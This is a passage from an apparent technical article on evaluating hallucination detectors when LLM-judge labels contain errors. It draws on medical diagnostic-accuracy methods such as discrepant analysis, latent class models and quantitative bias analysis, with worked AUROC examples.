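| Specificity of A | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Specificity of B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The re-check makes the labels much more accurate and brings B's measured results close to their true values. A's measured results end up better than their true values, so A seems better than B even though the two are equally good. A paper that proposes A and re-checks only the labels that conflict with A's output would wrongly report that A wins, even with a perfect second judge. An imperfect second judge can make the bias larger, especially if its mistakes resemble A's.

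A 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues says that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives it as an example of how a study can introduce bias. Laboratories still use it. For example, *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* re-examined 62 conflicting results and reported that agreement on positive samples rose to 95.3%.

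*Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* describes a less obvious way for the test under study to influence its own labels. For four viruses, when the test and the comparison method disagreed, the laboratory ran a third method and took the majority result. A third result cannot change the majority when the first two agree, so this is the same as a three-way vote on every sample, with the test's own result as one of the votes. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* follows a better practice, reporting the extra test results but leaving the original performance figures unchanged.

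Researchers can save money without this bias by using a third judge only when the first two disagree with each other, rather than when a judge disagrees with the detector. With the example error rates, the two judges disagree on about 225 of 1,000 answers. Using the third judge only on those answers gives the same labels as a majority vote of all three judges on every answer. If a person settled the 225 disagreements perfectly instead, the detector's observed AUROC would be about 0.788, still below 0.80, because both judges make the same mistake on about 18 answers and nobody checks them.

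Checking a weighted random sample of the cases where the judges agree can reveal those shared mistakes. For the chlamydia data, Alonzo and Pepe calculate that running the extra test on half, rather than all, of the patients whom both tests cleared would raise the standard error of the sensitivity estimate by only 15%.

### Expert panels and uncertain cases

Some conditions have no useful fixed rule for diagnosing them, so doctors use a panel of experts, who review all the evidence about a patient and agree on a diagnosis. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) reviews how studies do this. A panel can weigh evidence that a fixed rule ignores, but another panel might decide differently. For language models, the equivalent is a group of annotators who discuss each answer, or several judges that exchange arguments before they label it.

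Panels usually have to answer yes or no, even when they are unsure. In an abstract from *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2018), Jenniskens and colleagues warn that this ignores the uncertainty and can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. Dendukuri and colleagues make the same objection to composites. They point out that a researcher estimating accuracy doesn't need a yes-or-no decision, unlike a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient.

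Suppose a panel examines 1,000 answers. It assigns a 95% probability of hallucination to 300 answers, 5% to 500 and a borderline 45% to the other 200. If these probabilities are accurate, 285 + 25 + 90 = 400 answers are hallucinated. Choosing the more likely label for each answer marks all 200 borderline answers as correct, so the apparent hallucination rate is 30% instead of 40%. If the detector's scores are unrelated to the panel's probabilities within each true class, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.736.

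Keeping the probabilities corrects the hallucination rate but not necessarily the AUROC. If a researcher counts each borderline answer as 45% hallucinated and 55% correct and weights the pairs accordingly, the AUROC in this example falls further, to 0.69, because every borderline answer then contributes to both sides of the comparison. Leaving out the borderline answers gives 0.77 but may remove the hardest part of the test. It is safer to report results with and without them, along with how many there were.

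Disagreement between judges can also point to faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using it to find questions to exclude. They inspected the answers their judges disagreed on most to see whether the reference answers were sound. The exclusion rule should not use the detector's score, because that would bring back the problem with discrepant analysis.

### How often judges share mistakes

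All the gains from voting in the earlier table depend on independent errors. If three judges make identical mistakes, a majority vote produces the same labels as one judge, and the observed AUROC stays at 0.718. Several studies published in 2026 measured how far real judges fall between these extremes. They mark each verdict as right or wrong against trusted labels, then calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. The average correlation, ρ, gives an effective number of votes:

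effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges. The result is n votes when ρ is 0 and one vote when ρ is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers were scored against the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

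Sentence pairs like these are often ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. However, ambiguity does not explain most of the result, since the judges supplied only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (the randomness of the model's output) hardly changed the correlation, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

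Better judges can share even more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on RewardBench, where a judge has to pick the better of two responses. Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which left about 3.5 effective votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which left 1.4 effective votes, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

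Choosing judges from different companies may therefore help less than it seems. In the RewardBench experiment, the average correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data, found a clearer difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Even so, the 21 configurations provided only about 2.6 effective votes.

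The effective number of votes describes how much the average verdict varies, and it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, as Hossain and colleagues point out. To see what correlation could do to AUROC, suppose that on some share of answers, chosen at random, all the judges give one shared verdict, and on the rest they judge independently. The error correlation within each true class then equals that share. With the example judge, a 40% hallucination rate and a true AUROC of 0.80, a majority vote gives these observed values:

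| Error correlation | Three judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| 0.21 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| 0.39 | 0.749 | 0.767 |
| 0.56 | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| 1 | 0.718 | 0.718 |

With a correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number of judges would do no better than three independent ones. Real judges may share mistakes in other patterns, so the exact values are only illustrative. But Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that such a limit can exist. Under the conditions they describe, methods that assume independent votes keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges the researcher adds, even though every judge is better than chance.

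The evidence on whether a panel beats its best member is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Kohli found almost no difference on one dataset (72.0% for the panel and 71.8% for the best judge), but on another the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. A panel can do worse than its best judge even when the judges' errors are independent, if some judges are much less accurate than others. For example, if one judge is right 95% of the time and two others are right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 94.4% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely improved on a simple vote in Kohli's tests. Researchers need trusted labels to know which judge is best.

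Adding weaker judges can make the errors more independent but still leave the majority vote less accurate than that of a few strong judges. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weak ones, which raised the effective votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six strong models and 93.3% for just the three from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

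None of these correlations comes from judges labelling short factual answers, where they could be higher or lower. A researcher can measure the correlations on the audited answers, and Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, suggest reporting the correlations between medical tests and considering whether to drop a test that correlates strongly with another, which is sensible advice for judges too.

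### Averaging the AUROC instead of the labels

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend SP-MoJI (selective prediction using a mixture of judges and instructions), which averages a detector's AUROC over several judges. The judges can differ in model, prompt or both. This is different from combining their labels into one and computing a single AUROC. With three independent judges like the one in the worked example, the average AUROC is still about 0.718, while the majority label gives 0.768.

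Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise against the medical equivalent, which is to compare a new test with each reference test separately and average the results. They prefer a composite, which can be less biased when the tests correct one another's mistakes. The example supports them if the aim is to get close to the true AUROC. The advantage of SP-MoJI is that the result depends less on a single judge, prompt or random draw of the judge's output. It also produces a separate AUROC for each judge, so readers can see how much the choice of judge matters.

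With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC across possible judges reached 0.04, or about 8 points either way at 95% confidence. That is as large as many published differences between detectors. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and further gains were small after about ten calls. If researchers fix the set of judges in advance, SP-MoJI also prevents them from choosing a label source that suits their preferred method.

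The standard deviation measures only differences between judges. If every judge wrongly flags long answers, all the AUROCs shift in the same direction, and their average can be wrong even when the standard deviation is small. Adding judges also does not reduce the sampling error from having a limited number of answers. Hossain and colleagues show how treating every verdict as a separate observation can mislead. They drew many samples of 100 response pairs from one part of RewardBench, with ten verdicts per pair. In 28% of the samples, a test that treated the 1,000 verdicts as independent found a significant difference, while a test that treated each of the 100 pairs as one observation did not.

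Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested judges on COLLIE, a task where software can check the answer exactly. A model has to write text that meets stated constraints, and a valid text can mean something completely different from the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt rewritten for the task, produced a ranking of detectors that correlated with the ranking from the exact check. Averaging over more judges with the original prompt would have made the ranking more stable but still wrong.

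## Estimating error rates without trusted labels

A majority vote combines several judges' labels but doesn't estimate how often each judge is wrong. An audit does, but it requires hand labels. Latent class models, which medical statisticians have used for decades, are meant to estimate these error rates from the judges' labels alone. They treat the true label of each answer as unobserved and infer the error rates from how often the judges agree. Without hand labels, they require an assumption about how the judges' mistakes are related, and most of the debate over these models is about that assumption.

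### The basic model

Suppose three judges label every answer. Each answer belongs to one of two hidden classes, hallucinated or correct, and each judge has its own sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Together with the hallucination rate r, that makes seven unknown numbers. The basic model assumes conditional independence, so the chance that all three judges flag an answer is:

P(all three flag) = r × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

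The other seven patterns of flags and passes have similar formulas. If all three judges match the one in the worked example (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.85) and 40% of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the expected results are:

| Judges that flag the answer | Expected answers | Share truly hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 293.6 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 131.6 | 0.738 |
| 1 | 205.9 | 0.052 |
| 0 | 368.9 | 0.001 |

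A researcher can count the answers with each pattern but cannot see the last column. To fit the model, the researcher finds the seven numbers that best reproduce those counts, then calculates the last column with Bayes' rule.

The counts can determine the model's unknowns only if they provide at least as many free frequencies as there are unknowns. K judges can produce 2^K patterns, and because the pattern frequencies add up to 1, only 2^K − 1 of them are free to vary. The model has 2K + 1 unknowns. Two judges give 3 free frequencies for 5 unknowns, which is too few. Three judges give 7 for 7, and four give 15 for 9. Having enough frequencies is not always sufficient. For example, if one of three judges labels at random, its labels provide no information about the other two.

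Hui and Walter's 1980 model, which Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) call traditional in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, needs only two tests. If two judges label two sets of answers with different hallucination rates, each set gives 3 frequencies, for a total of 6. There are also 6 unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two hallucination rates. The numbers match only if each judge has the same error rates on both sets.

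### Fitting the model

Machine learning researchers usually know this model by the names of Dawid and Skene, who published a way to fit it in 1979. Their version also handles labels with more than two categories. The method, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between guessing the truth and estimating the error rates:

1. Guess the true label of each answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate the hallucination rate and each judge's error rates.
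3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to give each answer a new probability of being hallucinated.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each answer in proportion to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

With the counts above, the majority vote gives an estimated hallucination rate of 0.425, a sensitivity of 0.897 and a specificity of 0.881. The next round lowers the estimated hallucination rate to 0.417, and the estimates eventually settle at the true values.

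A researcher cannot tell from the counts which hidden class is which. Swapping the names of the two classes changes the hallucination rate to 0.60 and each judge's sensitivity to 0.15 and specificity to 0.10, but the expected counts stay the same. Statisticians call this label switching, and they usually rule out the swapped solution by assuming that judges do better than chance, so that J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is above zero.

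That assumption can fail. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) withheld the reference answers on the harder part of their benchmark, and all seven judges then had a J of zero or below.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

The estimates come from the covariance between two judges' labels, which is the share of answers both judges flag minus the share both would flag if their labels were unrelated. In the worked example, two judges both flag 0.4 × 0.90² + 0.6 × 0.15² = 33.75% of answers. Each judge flags 45%, so both would flag 0.45² = 20.25% if their labels were unrelated. The covariance is therefore 0.3375 − 0.2025 = 0.135.

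Under conditional independence, the judges' labels move together only because both respond to the truth. That gives a simple formula:

covariance of judges 1 and 2 = r(1 − r) × J₁ × J₂

With r = 0.40 and J = 0.75 for both, this is 0.24 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.135, as before. Three judges form three pairs, and combining the covariances isolates each judge in turn:

J₁² = (cov₁₂ × cov₁₃) / (cov₂₃ × r(1 − r))

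Here J₁² = 0.135 / 0.24 = 0.5625, so J₁ = 0.75. The hallucination rate comes from how often all three judges agree, which the pairs alone do not show.

### When judges share mistakes

Now suppose judges 1 and 2 sometimes make the same mistakes, which adds 0.02 to their covariance within each true class. All three judges are still equally accurate. The covariance of judges 1 and 2 rises to 0.155, while the other two covariances stay at 0.135. If r stays fixed at 0.40, the formula estimates J as √(0.155/0.24) = 0.80 for judges 1 and 2. The estimate for judge 3, the only one whose mistakes are independent, drops to 0.70.

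The model attributes all agreement to the truth, so it counts shared mistakes as accuracy. The extra 0.02 is modest and corresponds to an error correlation of 0.22 among hallucinated answers and 0.16 among correct ones. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 between three strong models. The next table shows the results when the model also estimates r, along with a detector's AUROC after correction with the estimated error rates. The measured AUROC is 0.718 whichever single judge provides the labels.

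| | Truth | Estimate with 0.02 of shared error | Estimate with a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J of judges 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| J of judge 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| AUROC corrected with judge 1's rates | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.745 |
| AUROC corrected with judge 3's rates | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.859 |

The model has seven unknowns to fit seven frequencies, so it reproduces all the counts exactly in each case, and no test of fit can reveal the problem. But the gap between the last two rows is a useful warning, because the corrected AUROC should not depend on which judge supplied the labels. In the extreme case where judges 1 and 2 always give the same label, the model estimates zero error rates for both and a J of 0.55 for judge 3.

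### The dispute in medicine

According to Subtil and colleagues, Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that latent class models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. A model with independent errors and one with shared errors would both fit the table above perfectly, so the counts cannot be used to choose between them.

Some medical researchers also object that the hidden class is whatever best explains the pattern of test results and has no clinical definition. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) reports, citing Pepe and Janes among others, that this can make the model look like a black box to doctors. The class might correspond to a related condition instead of the intended one.

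Asselineau and colleagues still defend the method where the condition is clearly defined and every test has an established biological basis. That is why it is popular for infections, where a bacterium is either present or absent and the tests detect the organism itself, its DNA or its proteins. They also point out that discrepant analysis and composite references have serious faults of their own.

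Their study of *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, shows what careful use involves. The usual reference test grows the bacterium from a stool sample, but it is fragile and sometimes dies before it can grow. The researchers had results for 623 patients in Bordeaux and Lyon from this culture test, a PCR test and three tests that detect the bacterium's proteins. The three protein tests work in similar ways, so they might well make the same mistakes.

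Asselineau and colleagues fitted three models. The first assumed independent errors, the second allowed a shared source of error across all five tests, and the third allowed one only among the protein tests. They fitted each model from 100 different sets of starting values, because EM and similar methods can settle on a local optimum. Overall goodness-of-fit tests rejected the first two models but not the third, although its p-values were only just above the cutoff and a closer check found unexplained agreement within two pairs of the five tests.

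The third model estimated that culture had a sensitivity of 82%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 90%, and that 10.5% of patients were infected, compared with 9.0% by culture alone. Two of the protein tests had a sensitivity and specificity above 97%. These results are believable partly because they fit what biologists already knew about culture. Without that knowledge, the choice between models would depend on few patients, because all five tests agreed for 90% of the sample and only 10 of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred in three or more patients.

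### Models that allow shared mistakes

The shared source of error in that study is a random effect, a hidden number for each patient that shifts the chance of a positive result on several tests at once. For language models, it could represent how easy a hallucination is to spot. Cerullo and colleagues call a flexible version the latent trait model. In their notation, a test's sensitivity for case n is:

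sensitivity for case n = Φ(a + b × γₙ)

Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve, γₙ is the hidden number for case n, and b is how strongly the test depends on γₙ. A judge with b = 1 and an overall sensitivity of 0.90 would catch 99.8% of hallucinations one standard deviation easier than average, but 79% of those one standard deviation harder.

One hidden number cannot describe every pattern of shared mistakes. For example, two judges might both tend to misjudge dates while two others tend to misjudge names. A multivariate probit model gives every pair of judges its own correlation within each true class. With five judges, that adds 20 correlations to the 11 basic unknowns. The total of 31 equals the number of free frequencies. The latent trait model adds only 10 unknowns to the basic 11.

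Cerullo and colleagues simulated five tests to compare these models. The table shows results for the case where the correlations varied widely between pairs and the tests' sensitivities ranged from 55% to 70%. Each value is the sum of the typical errors in estimated sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points.

| Model | 300 patients | 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 12.2 | 9.3 |
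| Latent trait | 11.1–12.4 | 13.3–13.7 |
| Multivariate probit, best version | 8.8 | 4.2 |

The latent trait model did worse with more data than with less, and worse than the model that ignored shared mistakes. A larger sample concentrated its estimates more tightly around the wrong pattern of correlations. When the simulated tests were independent, the simplest model did best with 3,000 patients. The probit model is the safest of the three, but its best version relied on well-chosen prior assumptions about the correlations, and someone who picks judges from a list of available models may not know enough to choose them well.

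A researcher can also vary the amount of shared error and see how the results change. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) note in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that the tests' error rates limit how much their errors can covary. For two judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.90, the covariance among hallucinated answers must lie between −0.01 and 0.09, which leaves far more room for the judges to share mistakes than to offset them.

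### ROC curves without a gold standard

The same approach can estimate a detector's whole ROC curve. Suppose the detector gives a high score to 70% of hallucinated answers and 20% of correct ones. If its scores are unrelated to the judges' errors within each true class, then in any group of answers with the same pattern of labels:

share with high scores = 0.20 + 0.50 × share truly hallucinated

The first table gives the share truly hallucinated for each number of flags. The expected share with high scores is 0.697 for three flags, 0.569 for two, 0.226 for one and 0.201 for none. Plotted against the share truly hallucinated, these four points lie on a straight line. Extending the line to a hallucinated share of 0 gives the detector's false-positive rate, and extending it to a share of 1 gives its sensitivity. Repeating this at every threshold traces the ROC curve.

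Two points are enough to fit a line, so having four also lets us check whether the relationship is linear. If the points follow a curve, the detector's scores may depend on the judges' errors, or the estimated shares may be wrong. For instance, answers the judges disagree on are probably harder than average, and a detector may struggle with them too.

An alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of the detector's scores, such as one bell curve for hallucinated answers and another for correct ones. A strong enough assumption makes it possible to separate the scores into two groups without any judges. This is risky for hallucination detectors because the two groups might be long and short answers rather than hallucinated and correct ones.

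### Asking one judge many times

Zhang and Martinez tested whether running one judge ten times on each answer could substitute for using ten judges. They collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, using three prompts and 250 answers with human labels. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the repeated verdicts on an answer had a correlation between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

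They first fitted a latent class model that assumed independent verdicts. It underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, typically by 0.31. None of its 42 nominal 95% intervals contained the true share of wrong answers that the judges accepted. The judges usually gave the same verdict all ten times, and the model treated that consistency as accuracy.

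Zhang and Martinez then proposed a beta-binomial model, which gives each answer its own probability of acceptance, even among answers of the same true class. One extra parameter controls how much these probabilities vary. It raises the minimum number of verdicts per answer from three to five, because four can leave two different solutions that fit equally well.

On the balanced part of the benchmark, the new model's intervals contained the true share of wrong answers accepted in 90% of cases, but only because they were very wide, averaging 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, a simpler way of fitting the model underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by about 0.10, even with ten verdicts per answer. The model reflects more accurately how little repeated verdicts can show.

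### Combining different judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model to represent mistakes that judges share. It gives every judge a tendency to flag answers and every pair of judges a tendency to flag the same ones. When the pair tendencies are the same for hallucinated and correct answers, the best way to combine the judgments is a weighted vote. When they differ, the amount of agreement is also evidence of whether an answer is hallucinated. For example, six judges could each flag half of the answers in both classes, which would make each judge useless alone. If they tended to vote as a block only on hallucinated answers, agreement among them would still suggest a hallucination.

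The evaluation covered six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks. The models learned from unlabelled examples, and the table shows how often the resulting labels were right.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independent errors | Ising, same pair terms | Ising, separate pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
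| Summarization | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These are large gains for a method that needs no extra labels. But the experiment measured the accuracy of the final labels, not of each judge's estimated error rates. Correcting AUROC requires those error rates, and the estimates can be wrong even when the labels improve. The most flexible model also has 43 unknowns for six judges, so it needs a large test set.

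*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) addresses judges that give ratings, such as 1 to 5, and differ in reliability. On a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene estimates 20 probabilities per judge because it ignores the order of the ratings. AGORA uses the order and needs only five numbers. In tests on 50 news summaries at a time, with 100 random panels of five judges, AGORA's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.545, compared with 0.514 for Dawid-Skene and 0.518 for a plain average.

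Ahn proves that with two categories the methods need the same number of items when both models' assumptions hold, so AGORA offers little advantage for standard yes-or-no hallucination labels. AGORA also assumes that the judges are independent and, as Ahn says, inherits any bias they all share.

### Do error rates stay constant across datasets?

The Hui-Walter method requires each judge to have the same error rates on both sets of answers. Suppose two judges have a sensitivity of 0.90 everywhere, but their specificity is 0.85 on a set with a 40% hallucination rate and 0.90 on one with a 10% rate. The method would estimate hallucination rates of 49% and 12%, with a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.91. These estimates look plausible and fit the data perfectly.

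Real differences in error rates can be larger. If two judges made independent errors at the rates GPT-5-mini had with the correctness prompt on Llama-3-8B's and Mistral-7B's answers, the Hui-Walter equations would give hallucination rates of 67% and 81%, when the true rates were 45% and 51%. They would also give an impossible specificity of 1.11. Answers from two different language models are therefore a poor choice for the two sets. Two random halves of one model's answers would have constant error rates, but they would also have the same hallucination rate, and the method needs those rates to differ. The best hope is to split one model's answers by a feature that predicts hallucination but does not affect the judges' error rates, and such a feature is hard to find.

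*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that one judge with constant error rates and a J above zero can rank language models by hallucination rate, given enough answers. Researchers don't need to know the error rates, because the share of answers the judge flags always rises with the hallucination rate. With three or more grades, such as correct, partly correct and hallucinated, constant error rates no longer guarantee a correct ranking.

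The two-grade guarantee also fails when error rates vary between models. This is why both judges in Fiedler's biology test favoured the less accurate model.

### Should the detector be in the model?

A researcher with two judges might set a threshold on the detector's scores and use the detector as the third test. Medical studies often include the test being evaluated in this way. In the campylobacter study, the new tests helped determine the hidden class that the researchers measured them against. This causes no bias if the errors are independent.

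If the detector's errors are not independent of the judges' errors, its estimated J can be too high. Suppose the detector has a true J of 0.50, two judges each have a true J of 0.75, and the detector's errors have a covariance of 0.02 with those of one judge. With r fixed at 0.40, the detector's estimated J is 0.55. The estimate for the judge that shares its errors rises to 0.83, and the estimate for the other judge falls to 0.68. Long answers could easily cause an overlap like this.

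It is safer to estimate the judges' error rates without the detector and use the same rates for every detector in the comparison. This requires at least three judges. The judges' errors must still be independent of the detectors' scores, because the AUROC correction also relies on this assumption.

### Does the hidden class mean factual correctness?

Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, 300 are correct but include details missing from the reference, and 300 are correct and brief. Two judges flag every unsupported detail, and a third flags only factual errors. All three apply their own definitions perfectly.

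The latent class model fits these labels exactly with a hallucination rate of 70%. It estimates that the first two judges make no errors and that the third has a sensitivity of 0.57. The third judge is the only one that applied the intended definition, but it gets the worst estimate because the other two outnumber it. The choice of judges and prompts can change what the hidden class is, whereas a laboratory's choice of tests doesn't change whether a bacterium is present.

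### Dropping the assumption about shared mistakes

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, find that if judges' errors may depend on one another in any way, the hallucination rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, whatever labels the judges give. They argue that allowing such dependence is realistic because language models share training data and methods. The judges might all be responding to something unrelated to the truth, and adding more judges cannot rule that out. Assuming that judges flag hallucinated answers at least as often as correct ones does not help, because they could still flag both equally often.

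Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If a judge's sensitivity is at least a, its specificity is at least b and it flags a share q of answers, then:

(q + b − 1) / b ≤ hallucination rate ≤ q / a

For the judge in the worked example, with q = 0.45, a = 0.90 and b = 0.85, the hallucination rate must lie between 35% and 50%. The range is wide because the judge might be better than these minimums.

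Chen and colleagues applied the bounds to 1,000 texts, of which experts had marked 65% as toxic. GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871, which put the toxic share between 50% and 71%. Allowing for uncertainty in those two figures widened the range to between 47% and 74%. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were less accurate and did not narrow the range further. If the researchers had recorded only how many models flagged each text, and not which ones, the 50% to 71% range would have been 35% to 73%. Saving each judge's label separately takes almost no extra effort and avoids that loss of precision.

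The bounds are less useful when the researcher has a random audit of the same answers. If the researcher sets a and b from an audit of 80 hallucinated and 120 correct answers, the example judge would give a range of roughly 29% to 56%. The hallucination rate in the audit itself gives a narrower range of about 33% to 47%.

### What a few audited labels add

Even a small audit can show what each hidden class represents and whether the judges are applying the intended definition. Zhang and Martinez prove that when some answers are labeled, their model works with only two verdicts per answer and without the assumption that J is above zero.

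In their experiments, labelling 10% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.122 to 0.027 when J was above zero. The true benefit is probably smaller, because they chose which answers to label so that the sample matched the real proportions of right and wrong answers, which a researcher would not know in advance. The labels did not help classify the remaining answers. For judges with a J of about 0.16, labelling 5% of the answers made the classification worse, and 6 of 15 fits ranked right and wrong answers in reverse.

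An audit can also reveal shared mistakes directly. Suppose it covers 200 answers, 80 hallucinated and 120 correct. If two judges from the worked example make independent errors, they should both be wrong about 3.5 times. With 0.02 of shared error, the expected number is 7.5, which is hard to distinguish from chance. With a correlation of 0.56, it is about 16, which is easy to distinguish from chance. An audit of this size can therefore detect the dependence that moved the corrected AUROC to 0.745 or 0.859, but it may well miss the milder dependence that moved it by 0.02.

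## Testing whether a result survives label errors, and reporting it

Some researchers cannot afford an audit, and readers of a finished paper usually cannot relabel its answers. Both can still work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change the paper's conclusion.

### Quantitative bias analysis

Medical researchers call this quantitative bias analysis. They choose plausible error rates for the reference standard, recalculate the result for each combination of rates, and check whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

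*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues, 2026) evaluated commercial software for detecting strokes on head CT scans. The reference standard was the agreed diagnosis of two radiologists, supplemented by follow-up scans and the patient's later condition where available. The software flagged 119 of the 201 scans diagnosed with an ischemic stroke, a sensitivity of 0.592, and only 2 of the other 1,218. The dataset kept the agreed diagnosis but not each radiologist's own reading, so the researchers could not measure how often the radiologists had disagreed.

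Instead, they assumed that the reference standard had a sensitivity of 0.95, 0.97 or 0.99 and a specificity of 0.97, 0.99 or 0.999, giving nine combinations. For each combination, they worked backwards from the observed counts to the counts a perfect reference would have produced. They assumed that, within each true class, the reference's errors were unrelated to the software's.

If the diagnoses had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.97, about 38 of the 201 diagnosed strokes would be false alarms. Only about 165 scans would show a real stroke, and the software would have caught 120 of them, so its sensitivity would rise to 0.728. If the diagnoses had a specificity of 0.999 instead, the software's sensitivity would be 0.596. The conclusion that the software misses many strokes holds in both cases, but its exact sensitivity remains uncertain.

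The other six combinations gave impossible results. The software flagged 121 scans, and the reference labelled 119 of them (98.3%) as strokes. A reference with a sensitivity of 0.97 would be expected to label at most 117 as strokes, even if every flagged patient had one. Estimating the true counts therefore gives a negative number of flagged patients without a stroke.

Halil and colleagues go too far in concluding that the reference standard's sensitivity must be above about 0.983. If the sensitivity were 0.97 and all 121 patients had strokes, the reference would miss two or fewer about 29% of the time by chance. The radiologists and the software may also find the same obvious strokes and miss the same faint ones, in which case the reference could catch 98% of the strokes that the software flags and far fewer of the rest. An impossible result shows that the data conflict with the assumptions,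 but not which assumption is wrong. Chen and colleagues, whose bounds on the hallucination rate appeared earlier, likewise treat an empty range as evidence against the assumed error rates.

A second version of the analysis draws the error rates at random from probability distributions, so likely values count for more. Halil and colleagues made 50,000 draws, with an average sensitivity of 0.92 and an average specificity of 0.98. Only 15 draws gave possible results, with a median corrected sensitivity of 0.656. That would have looked like an ordinary estimate if the paper had not reported the other 49,985 draws. The researchers rightly call this part exploratory and rely on the grid.

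### Applying it to an AUROC of 0.718

In the worked example, the judge flags 45% of the answers and the detector's measured AUROC is 0.718. If label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the earlier correction can be written in terms of the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and the share q that it flags:

corrected AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) × q(1 − q) × [1/(sensitivity − q) + 1/(specificity − (1 − q))]

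Suppose the researcher believes that the judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.80 and 0.90. The corrected AUROC is then:

| | Specificity 0.80 | Specificity 0.85 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.85 | 0.851 | 0.815 | 0.789 |
| Sensitivity 0.90 | 0.836 | 0.800 | 0.774 |
| Sensitivity 0.95 | 0.824 | 0.788 | 0.762 |

A claim that the detector's AUROC is above 0.75 holds in all nine cells of the table, but a claim that it is above 0.80 fails in at least one. An audit would help most by measuring specificity more precisely, because lowering specificity from 0.85 to 0.80 changes the result more than twice as much as lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85.

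Some error rates are impossible here too. If the specificity were below 0.55, the judge would be expected to flag more than 45% of the answers even if all were correct. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity below about 0.69 would require an AUROC above 1.

The random version takes four steps:

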